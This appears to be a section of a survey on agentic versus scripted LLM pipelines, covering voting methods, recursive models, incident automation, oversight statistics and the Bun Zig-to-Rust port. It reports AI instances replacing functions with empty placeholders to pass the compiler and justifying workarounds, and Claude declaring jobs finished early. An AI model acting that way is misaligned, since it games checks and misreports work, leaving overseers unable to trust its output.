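The sum runs over the true top *k* categories, and Δᵢ is category *i*'s share of the texts minus the share of the category ranked *r* + 1. The bound is conservative. With 32 batches of 1,000 texts, 20 categories and *r* = *k* = 5, it guarantees 95% success only if the fifth category's share exceeds the sixth's by about 15 percentage points.

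TADA-Agent instead chooses *r* by simulation on a sample of the data. In tests with close rankings, keeping five categories per batch recovered the true top five 74% to 91% of the time, and keeping ten raised this to at least 98.5%. The tests show that a script can set this part of the outer control, but they assumed perfect labelling, so they don't measure how well a model would name and merge the categories.

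### Whether a model-driven loop must fail

*LLM-as-Code* argues that agents omit items because each choice of the next step is a random draw with some chance of error, a structural problem that better models can't remove. In its example, a job requires fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A model that controls the loop may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop early, while three lines of code would visit every page exactly once.

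If each choice goes wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, a loop over *n* items has no errors with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is 1%, this probability is 92% for eight pages but 0.004% for 1,000. If *ε* is 0.01%, it is 90% for 1,000 pages. So code can give a guarantee that sampling can't, but how much that guarantee matters in practice depends on the error rate and the length of the list.

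The calculation also assumes that the model makes a new choice for every item and that nothing corrects a mistake. A model can instead write a loop over the items, as in TADA-Agent. *LLM-as-Code* objects that a generated plan is still sampled from the model and may be wrong. That is true, but there is only one plan to test, and its chance of being wrong need not grow with the length of the list. A validator can also compare the finished pages with the original list and send back any items whose pages are missing.

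The experiments in the paper don't establish that the failure is structural. The eight-page job is an illustration, and the paper gives no count of how often real models skip or repeat a page. The main measurements come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. On the three groups of tasks that the developers targeted, their program-controlled system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 86.8% of the time within 15 steps. The same model's entry on the public leaderboard reached 72.1% with up to 100 steps. Knowledge built into the system's code, as well as fixed control, could have contributed to its higher score. The results also don't include counts of skipped, repeated or prematurely ended work.

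Other results count against a strong reading of the claim. In the COBOL experiment, the model-controlled version had a slightly higher success rate. In the email search, a model still directed the work, but the agent covered all 250 messages once it could call semantic operators. It had skipped messages earlier because it chose a poor method, which better tools corrected.

The paper's point about cost is stronger. When a model controls a loop, the software usually sends it the whole history again at every turn. If each of 100 items adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. Separate calls would process 100,000 in total. Providers charge less for recently processed text, and software can shorten the history, but shortening it may delete a detail the model needs later. In the paper's design, each call receives the context of the functions that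 led to it and brief summaries of the work those functions completed.

*LLM-as-Code* limits its claim to work with a known structure. It accepts that a model may be the better controller for open-ended research.

### A million steps without an error

Errors are much more damaging when each step builds on the one before. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

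Errors compound as they do in the loop over web pages. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, its chance of completing the puzzle is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. To have even a 50% chance, it would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves. By contrast, a model that labels a million separate letters with 99.9% accuracy gets about 999,000 right.

The system, called MAKER, gives each model call a single move. The call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. Code discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format. It keeps requesting answers until one has *k* more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next step. If the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winning answer is correct with probability

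1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Accuracy of one call | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

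The method depends on small steps because if each call had to produce many moves, two answers would agree only if every move matched. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the paper's cost formula implies that having each call produce 10,000 moves instead of one would make the solution roughly 15,000 times as expensive.

Voting works less well when calls make the same mistake. At this accuracy, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only about one move in the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they allowed long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the customer letters, an ambiguous phrase might mislead every call in the same way, and more votes would then only confirm the wrong label.

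MAKER uses many model calls but leaves the model few decisions. The developers supplied the strategy, the division into single moves and the voting rules, so the model only had to apply the strategy to the current position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test reliable execution separately from finding a plan. In early experiments, they also had models propose and vote on ways to divide up a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

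The result also doesn't show that a million-step job can finish quickly, because only the votes on a given move can run in parallel. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days.

### When the model decides how to divide the input

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to divide the work. The system stores a long input as a variable in a programming session, and the model receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on those pieces, in a loop if necessary. After reading a shortened version of the output, it can write more code or give its answer. The model is an agent because it chooses each round of work, but code carries out the loops within a round.

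Two of the tests require a system to use nearly the whole input. In OOLONG, the system classifies the entries in a long list and combines the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it answers questions about pairs of entries. In a third test, BrowseComp-Plus, the system must find the evidence for each answer among 1,000 documents. In the recursive systems below, GPT-5 directed the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

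| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5 call | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 (input too long) |
| Recursive system, code but no calls on pieces | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Recursive system, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Recursive system, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, input in a file | 48.0 | 6.5 | 84.0 |

Calling a model on separate pieces of the input added 20 points on OOLONG, where the meaning of nearly every entry matters, but only three points on BrowseComp-Plus, where code could narrow the search. Zhang and colleagues observed that without these calls, the system had to rely on keywords for tasks like OOLONG.

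The comparison did not include a fixed pipeline that cuts the input into equal pieces and applies the same instruction to each. A developer could write one for OOLONG in a few lines, using a model to classify each entry and code to count the labels. The results therefore support dividing a long input, but they don't show that a model should decide how to divide it. A pipeline written for OOLONG would not meet the researchers' goal of a method that works on any input without task-specific code.

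Another experiment comes closer to testing the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues ran the recursive system with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, with and without instructions on how to break up the problems.

| Percentage solved | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.2 call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
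| Recursive system, no instructions | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive system, with instructions | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without the instructions, the system did much better than a single call in logic and chess but much worse in mathematics and computer science. With them, it did better in all five subjects. The model could carry out a good division of the work but often failed to find one by itself.

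The freedom to choose also made costs less predictable. On OOLONG, the system with one level of calls cost an average of $0.43 per task, with a standard deviation of $0.85. A single GPT-5 call cost an average of $0.14, with a standard deviation of $0.02. Zhang and colleagues attribute the system's high average to a few runs in which it struggled to find an answer.

The software in these experiments made all its calls one after another, so the experiments did not measure the benefit of parallel work. A later version in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives the model a function that sends a list of prompts at the same time. The model still determines what the list contains, and ordinary code runs the calls in parallel.

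## Records and surveys of systems in use

Few companies publish records of the same work moving from an agent to a fixed procedure. One exception is *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), which describes a platform that resolves tens of thousands of incidents a month on a large cloud network. According to the paper, the platform gives each new kind of fault to an agent, then gradually replaces the agent with ordinary code as the fault recurs. Malik works on networking for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

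### From agent to script in network operations

The platform handles each incident in one of three ways.

| Type of run | How it works | Tokens per run | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | An agent investigates within set limits and chooses its own steps | 10,000 to 50,000 | A person approves write operations |
| Hybrid | Code fixes the steps, and a model interprets, classifies or summarises at some of them | 1,000 to 5,000 | Code checks each action against a schema |
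| Deterministic | Code does everything without a model | None | Developers can verify the logic before the run |

The agent can read whatever it needs within its limits, but it pauses for approval before a write operation, which is one that changes something, such as a router's settings.

When an agent resolves a new fault, software turns the record of the run into a template for the next time the fault occurs. It lists in order the tool calls that led to the fix, works out the conditions on which the agent branched, replaces details such as device names with variables, and marks where a person gave approval.

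By default, a template becomes a hybrid procedure after at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations, provided at least 90% of runs followed the same sequence of actions. The hybrid version must also pass tests that software generates from the earlier successes, and no one may have recently overridden the agent. To become deterministic, the procedure needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent, so a fault has to recur about 60 times before code handles it alone. Written rules must also cover every input variation seen so far, all tests must pass without the model, and a person must review the logic.

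The platform also demotes procedures that fail, violate a safety rule or stop passing their tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a deterministic procedure could no longer read it. The platform demoted the procedure to hybrid so that a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

At launch, agents handled essentially every run. Eight months later, deterministic procedures handled about 45%, hybrid procedures 30% and agents 25%. The number of incidents roughly doubled in that time, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. Lower token use can account for the whole saving. By Malik's counts, a hybrid run uses about a tenth of the tokens of an agent run, so the new mix uses 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1, or 28%, of the tokens an all-agent system would use for the same number of incidents. Even with twice as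 many incidents, total token use would have fallen by 44%.

In this system, people supervised the agent runs. Malik lists human approval as a safeguard for those runs only, but does not say outright that deterministic runs skip it. Deterministic runs also finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to respond. Instead, a person reviews the logic once, before the final promotion. If that review took an hour and each approval took 3 minutes (invented figures), the review would save time from the 21st run onwards. By this account, the company could remove the approval step because the steps of each run were fixed.

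Malik's earlier paper on the platform, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), complicates that reading. It describes agents that are allowed to act without approval in stages. They first give advice, then act with approval, then act alone while people review the results afterwards, and finally act without human involvement in approved categories. Promotion depends on measures such as the success rate and how often people override the agent. An agent can therefore stop needing approval without becoming a script. However, these agents work from playbooks, which are written procedures based on how engineers resolved similar incidents, and they escalate unfamiliar faults to people. In both papers, people stop approving actions once the work has become predictable.

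The evidence comes from one author, Malik, who describes an employer's system at a single site. There was no control group, and Malik calls the cost figures observations rather than a controlled comparison. Cheaper models or a growing share of easy incidents could also have lowered the cost per incident. Malik reports that the platform resolves over 90% of common categories of incident without human intervention and that resolution times fell from hours to minutes, but does not give separate figures for agents and scripts. Even separate figures would be hard to compare, because the scripts handle the faults that recur most predictably. A fairer test would compare the last agent runs of each procedure with its first scripted runs.

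The agents still found the procedures, which the scripts could not do. In this respect the platform resembles the development service in Drexler's forecast, and it likewise saves less where most faults are new. Engineers could have written many of the same scripts from past incidents, but Malik does not measure how much work that would have taken.

### How much unattended work involves no agent

There appears to be no public figure for the share of model calls that go through the batch services of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. There also appear to be no public figures for model calls inside database queries or for code migrations that companies run as fixed pipelines. The experiments with semantic operators and COBOL programs show that such systems work, but they did not measure how many companies use them.

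The closest thing to a public statistic comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, a news summary of one edition, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. About 44% of the traffic through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call its models, involved coding.

This shows that businesses often hand Claude a task without working through it in conversation, but not how many of those businesses use agents. According to Anthropic's March 2026 edition, the index sorts conversations into five types of interaction, such as "directive", "feedback loop" and "task iteration", based on how the user and the model share the work. A program that sends 10,000 letters to Claude for labelling and an agent that investigates each customer's records could both count as automated.

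Anthropic would struggle to tell agents from fixed automation in its API traffic. It writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Without that link, a request from an agent's loop can look the same as one from a fixed pipeline. An accurate count of each would need records from the customers' own software, which contains the control flow.

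### What companies call agents

Interviews with developers show the control flow more clearly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. They collected the data between April and November 2025.

In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. An agent works freely within each task but cannot change the order of the tasks. Only one system explored without such constraints, in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

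Fifteen of the 20 systems could run asynchronously, without anyone having to wait for an answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Sixteen systems had predefined sequences, so at least 11 must have had both features. Much of the background work that companies credit to agents therefore runs on a schedule and in a sequence that developers chose.

These systems also still involved people. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their system took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In one interview, a team described an agent that suggests repairs to live systems; engineers then carry out the repairs. Other teams had a second model score each answer, sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a sample of the rest.

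Interviewed practitioners reported that systems taking minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. But a comparison with manual work measures the combined effect of everything that changed, including the use of a model at all. Similarly, 83% of survey respondents who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents, but the alternatives included both conventional software and human workers. Only 39% of respondents had compared their system with any such baseline.

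Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional networks and advertised the survey partly at events about agents. A company that runs a plain classifier overnight would have had little reason to take part. The sample therefore cannot show how common agents are, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of this. Models have also improved greatly since 2025, so developers may now allow more steps. The interviews are more useful for explaining why teams restricted their agents. The teams could not otherwise make them reliable enough, and few tasks outside programming had fast automatic checks.

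### How often people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's study of autonomy uses logs instead of interviews. It covers Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic had Claude judge each call, because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data.

About 73% of the API tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this difference partly to the difficulty of approving every action when there are many. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

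These percentages are shares of tool calls rather than of tasks or customers, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single message. They exclude requests without tools, so they would leave out a plain batch of letters. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff check the work later, so the true share with human involvement may be higher.

The study's autonomy ratings do not show whether a task needed an agent. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated routine system health checks 8.0 on average and automatically sending meeting reminders with gathered information 7.6. Scheduled software can often do such work with fixed steps.

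In Claude Code, users must approve each action unless they change the settings. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Users could still stay and redirect the agent after removing the approval step, so these sessions were not always unattended.

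The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and product improvements also contributed, and that models could already work with less supervision than they received. The company sells the product and has an interest in that conclusion, but its evidence supports the narrower point that how long an agent runs alone depends on its users' settings and habits as well as its ability.

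The logs also show why Claude stopped of its own accord.

| Reason Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was to ask for approval. A company that waived approval would still need someone to supply preferences, missing facts and passwords, either during the run or before it. A fixed pipeline needs the same information, but its developer has to ask for it in advance.

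Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 suggests that the product through which people use a model affects how often they take part, even when the model and the type of output stay the same. In Claude's chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post involved 13 rounds of exchange with the user. In Claude Code, the median session for similar requests had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also scored higher for autonomy on 26 of 31 types of output, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. But Claude Code also gives the model more freedom to choose its steps, and its users may differ, so the comparison again changes several things at once.

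### A company that doubled its output of code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Their data cover both output and supervision. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main version of the program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

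The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

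The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that had any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

| For every 100 pull requests before the mandate | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
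| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, as one would expect if careful review has a fixed cap. The company handled the rest through quick approvals and automatic review, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. With the same share of human review and the same load per reviewer, it could have handled only 1.5 times the original volume.

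Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, and the available measures show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain. Review also continued to cause delays. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

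The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, which include agents, but no one at the company tested a fixed pipeline on the same work. He and colleagues deliberately count the shift to automatic review as part of the effect of adopting AI, because adoption prompted the company to make that shift. The 46% therefore measures the whole change in working practice and cannot be divided among the models' ability to write code, their freedom to choose steps and the company's decision to review less.

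He and his colleagues consider the company a favourable case because it paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. In its older repositories (collections of project code), the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

Public code shows a similar decline in human review among some developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But it was already only about 50% for these contributors in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests, so AI cannot explain the whole difference. The typical gap between AI and non-AI pull requests was about 8 percentage points,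 and it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. A small number of people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed work.

### From more code to more software

A merged change may not have reached users yet. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra code produced with AI tools did. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

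With all the tools studied, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

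Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, that stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage's output responds to a small increase in its input, and *σ* measures how easily that input can replace effort at the stage. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. A large improvement in writing code therefore has little effect on releases unless review and the other later stages improve too.

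The estimate of *σ* comes from the shrinking gains, not from measurements of how reviewers spend their time. Part of this pattern could have other causes. Agents may write more lines to do the same job, and developers may generate more experimental code that they never intend to release. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users have not yet found them. Their data also exclude most internal company software, which never appears in an app store.

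The study offers a rough comparison between supervised and unsupervised agents. It distinguishes autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from synchronous agents, which a developer watches and approves in real time, and asynchronous agents, which work alone until they submit a pull request. Autocomplete raised commits to 1.4 times their earlier level. Adding synchronous agents raised them to 2.4 times that level, and adding asynchronous agents raised them about 17% further, to 2.8 times.

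This 17% does not measure the full value of removing people, because the developers chose which tools to adopt, many kept using the older ones alongside the new, and some products can work in either mode. A person also usually had to review the asynchronous agent's pull request before merging it, so the human check had only moved to the end of the task. The much larger step from autocomplete to synchronous agents gave the model control over files and tests while the developer remained present, but it coincided with better models. No tool in the study followed a fixed sequence of steps unattended, so the results cannot show how many of the extra commits a pipeline could have produced.

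## Case reports of long parallel runs

A few developers have described long unattended runs in enough detail to tell which decisions a script made and which a model made. They mostly wrote about projects that succeeded, and nobody repeated a project with a different design. Their reports therefore can't show how much an agent adds, but they show what people still had to do once they stopped approving individual items.

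### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The most detailed account concerns Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files and that the translation took 11 days. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

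Programmers must free memory explicitly in Zig, and Bun had many leaks and crashes because they forgot to free it or freed it twice. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to port Bun by hand, and he writes that the realistic alternative was to leave it in Zig.

The job was well suited to automation because the old code specified what the new code should do and was already split into separate files. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check either version.

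Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. An automated run then examined every field of every data structure and proposed a rule for how long it should stay in memory. Sumner read over the guide and the rules, then tried the procedure on three files. Each file went through three steps:

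1. One instance of Claude (a running copy with its own context) translated the file.
2. Two other instances compared the translation with the original and the guide, looking for errors.
3. A fourth instance applied the corrections.

The reviewing instances did not see the translator's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the Rust code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it would free memory that an outside library was still using, and that the library would later free the same memory again.

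Sumner then applied the same loop to all 1,448 files and adapted it for the later stages. In total, he ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", Claude Code's name for scripts that coordinate many instances.

| Stage | Items on the list | Check by ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Memory rules | Every field of every data structure | None |
| Translation | 1,448 files | None |
| Compilation | About 16,000 compiler errors | The compiler |
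| First runs | Crashes, grouped by Bun command | Whether the command runs |
| Local tests | Failing test files | The test suite |
| Tests on all platforms | Remaining failures on six platforms | The test suite |

At the peak, 64 instances ran at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of that code worked yet, because the translation stage relied entirely on models checking other models.

### Compiler errors as a queue

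Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 units that the compiler could process separately. After Claude reorganised the code for this, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow ran the compiler once for each unit, saved the errors to a file and grouped them by source file. Sixteen loops then worked through the groups. In each loop, one instance fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections.

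The compiler listed the errors and would report any that remained the next time it ran. Nobody had to choose the next error or approve a fix.

The stage produced 1,610 commits. At 3 minutes per review, as in the earlier examples, one person would have needed ten working days to approve them all. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the instances fixed errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

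According to the commit log in Sumner's post, the instances made 944 commits between midnight and 5 a.m., only 21 in the next four hours, and 1,153 between 9 and 11 a.m. Sumner attributes the project's uneven pace to a disk setting he had forgotten to change, which allowed one slow search to freeze the machine for minutes. He does not discuss the four-hour lull, but a person on watch could have investigated it at 5 a.m.

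### What Sumner did during the run

Several of the workflows went wrong in ways Sumner had not foreseen. About two minutes into the full translation, instances that shared a working copy of the code began to set aside or erase one another's changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to ban the commands responsible. Giving every instance its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the work among four copies with 16 instances each.

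In the compilation stage, some instances cleared errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

Some of the tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and instructions to the instances were not enough to contain them. Sumner used the operating system to limit memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

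For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' output, looked for problems and asked Claude to edit the loops. His principle was to fix the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. He also checked whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read much of the Rust code beside the original. At the end, he confirmed that the tests were running, tried the program himself and merged the result.

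Sumner therefore no longer approved individual items, but he still supervised the process. This kind of supervision scales better than approval because one correction applies to every later item. Even if he had watched for ten hours a day (an invented figure) on all 11 days, he would have had about one minute for each of the project's 6,502 commits. A port twice the size would not necessarily have needed twice as many corrections to the loops.

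It also means the run was unattended only for hours at a time. No script handled the case where instances erased one another's work, and nobody tested whether a model in charge of the whole project would have noticed the placeholders.

### How well the port turned out

Sumner reports that Bun passed its entire test suite on all six platforms before he merged the port, with no tests skipped or deleted. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the pass rate as 99.8%, which would leave about 120 of those tests failing. Neither account explains the difference.

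By July, the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also performed a necessary update. Rust omits that type of check from the version users receive, so the update ran only in the developers' test version. In another case, an instance had left a temporary value with a note to replace it later. The value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. Both errors had passed the reviewing models and the tests.

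Early use has been encouraging. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that the copy Anthropic distributes contains it. A test script from Prisma, a software company that uses Bun, exceeded 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions on the old version but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. Bun had its first stable release since the port on August 20, as Willison noted.

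Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, makes the sharpest criticism in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He admits he had not expected the technology to be capable of the port, but objects that Sumner merged a million lines of code that people had not reviewed, relying on a test suite that had failed to catch the bugs in the old version. He also argues that some of the improvements Sumner credits to Rust, such as faster execution and a smaller program, were available in Zig. Kelley is not a neutral critic, since Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the Zig foundation and he describes a breakdown in relations.

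His objection about the tests is serious. The suite can show that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations it covers, but it had missed the memory errors that led to the port. Sumner relies on the Rust compiler to catch those, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot enforce all its usual guarantees. Sumner read part of the code and two models checked it, so "unreviewed" is too strong, but no person read all of it. At 500 lines an hour (an invented rate), reading the million added lines would take a full working year, so requiring a person to review every line would have cancelled most of the time saved.

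The port shows that a large job can run with thousands of steps that no one approved, but not how much of it needed agents. The translation stage resembles the COBOL experiment, in which a fixed pipeline did about as well as an agent with fewer tokens. A script that made one call to translate each file and two to review it might have been enough for that stage. The case for agents is stronger in the later stages. The cause of a failing test may be in any of hundreds of files, and what an instance should read next depends on what it has just found.

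### Scripts that a model writes

According to *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature Sumner used, a user describes a task, Claude writes a JavaScript script for it, and ordinary software runs the script in the background. The script starts subagents, which each handle one piece of the work and return a result. In a normal Claude Code session, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into its context. In a workflow, the script determines what starts next and stores the results, so Claude receives only the final answer.

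The documentation gives a short example that looks for missing login checks in a web application:

1. One subagent lists the program files in a folder, in a format that the script can read.
2. The script starts a subagent for each file on the list to inspect it.
3. The script collects the findings and drops any empty results.

The loop covers every file on the list, but a model made the list and may have left some files out. A subagent that fails returns an empty result, which the last step removes, so an audit of 500 files could return 480 results without listing the 20 missing ones. A developer can add a line of code that finds missing results by comparing the results with the list, and can use a command instead of a model to produce the list.

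The software also does some of the repairs that a person might otherwise do. According to Anthropic's documentation, it restarts a stalled subagent up to five times. If someone stops a run, the software can reuse the results of subagents that had already finished. When a subagent's answer does not match the required format, the software requests another and stops after five attempts. None of these repairs requires a model to decide what to do.

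*Ingest*, an outside summary of the documentation as of June 2026, lists a limit of 16 subagents at once and 1,000 per run. Sumner's four parallel workflows of 16 instances fit that limit. The summary adds that users cannot give input during a run, so anyone who wants to approve one stage before the next begins must run each stage as a separate workflow.

Approval can instead come before the run. Depending on the settings, Claude Code either shows the user the planned phases and offers the script for inspection, or starts immediately. Users can also authorise the necessary tools in advance so that a long run does not stop for permission. A person who approves a script checks the plan once for any number of items, much as the engineers in Malik's network platform reviewed a procedure before it was automated. Unlike that procedure, which involved no model after the review, a workflow still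 starts agents whose actions nobody has seen.

Models therefore still make decisions at two points. Before the run, a model writes the control flow, including the stages, the number of reviewers and the stopping rule. Ordinary software then follows this script, while each subagent chooses the steps for its own item. The outer control is fixed once the run starts, but the inner control is agentic.

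How much the models decide can vary. A script may search for bugs until two rounds find nothing new, so a written rule ends the run but the models' findings determine when. The "ultracode" setting goes further by letting Claude decide which tasks need a workflow. Claude may then run several in succession, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. In the Bun port, by contrast, Sumner decided which workflow came next.

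### Why Anthropic moved the plan into code

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by two developers of Claude Code, describes three problems with having Claude plan and carry out a long task in one context:

- **Stopping early.** Claude may announce that a job is finished after completing only part of it, for example 35 of the 50 items in a security review.
- **Favouring its own work.** Claude tends to prefer its own findings, especially when it has to judge them against a list of criteria.
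- **Goal drift.** In a long session, the software repeatedly summarises the history to save space, and details such as a prohibited action can get lost.

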